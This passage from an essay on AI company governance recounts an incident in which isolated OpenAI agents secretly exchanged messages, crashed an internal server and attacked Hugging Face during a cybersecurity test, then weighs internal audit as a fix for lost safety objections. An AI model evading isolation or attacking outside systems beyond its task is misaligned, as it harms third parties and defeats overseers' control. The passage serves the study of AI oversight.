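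The Hugging Face incident suggests that the early stages are a weakness. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but nobody understood why it mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed three days later. OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after the victim announced the break-in. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier signs.

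These employees misjudged what they saw. As far as anyone knows, the leadership did not overrule them. A committee had the power to stop the work but could not act on a danger nobody had reported. In September, researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra led OpenAI to withhold the model, which shows that an objection can reach the leadership through this process, at least when senior managers share the concern.

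OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation on a model's capabilities, with limits for very sensitive information. This is a useful safeguard against lost objections, because a tester could check whether a finding had been left out. Regular private meetings between testers and the committee would be stronger, because they would skip four of the stages an objection otherwise passes through. These meetings would work best if the committee had its own technical staff to follow up what it heard.

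OpenAI's written rules matter less when its models advance beyond what the rules cover. As of September 2026, the company had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite promising a review at least once a year. OpenAI itself considered the original 2023 version obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The framework still had no detailed standards for a Critical model when OpenAI gave Astra that rating and announced safeguards for it. Reviewers therefore had no agreed standard to hold the company to, and the leadership's judgement carried even more weight.

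### Schuett's proposal for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has proposed a way to find such gaps. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* recommends the three lines of defence for AI developers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) develops the part on internal audit, arguing that the auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

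Schuett's auditors would examine how the company manages risk rather than repeat every test on every model. They could check whether testers had the time the company promised them, compare testers' notes with the summary that executives saw, and find out what happened to each objection. The board would then have a source of information other than the managers it supervises. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive concerns from whistleblowers, which would give the tester in the worked example a second route around the managers.

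Internal audit would have no power to stop a release, and its independence would depend on the board. A board dominated by the chief executive could ignore the auditors' reports or cut their budget. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit may not be enough, but considers it an obvious first step because other industries already use it.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the biggest companies. Ten auditors at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. A laboratory with 50 employees could hardly afford that and might share an outside auditor with others. The demand on safety specialists' time could be a bigger problem than the money. They would have to answer auditors' questions and, unless the company hired more people, could have less time for the testing that the audit is meant to protect.

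The lack of standards is more serious, because experts don't agree on how much testing makes an AI model safe enough to release. Auditors can still check simpler facts, such as whether a promised test took place or who approved an exception. They could start with these while researchers work out better standards for the models.

Auditors may also go easy on whoever hires them. In the Gujarat trial, auditors filed far fewer false reports when factories no longer chose and paid them. A company cannot fully remove this conflict for internal auditors, because they are its employees. But the board could control their appointment and pay, and an outside firm could repeat a sample of their work. For the yearly audits in Illinois, the state could go further by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fund. That would be hard at first because few firms have the necessary skills,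 and some of those already work for the developers they would audit.
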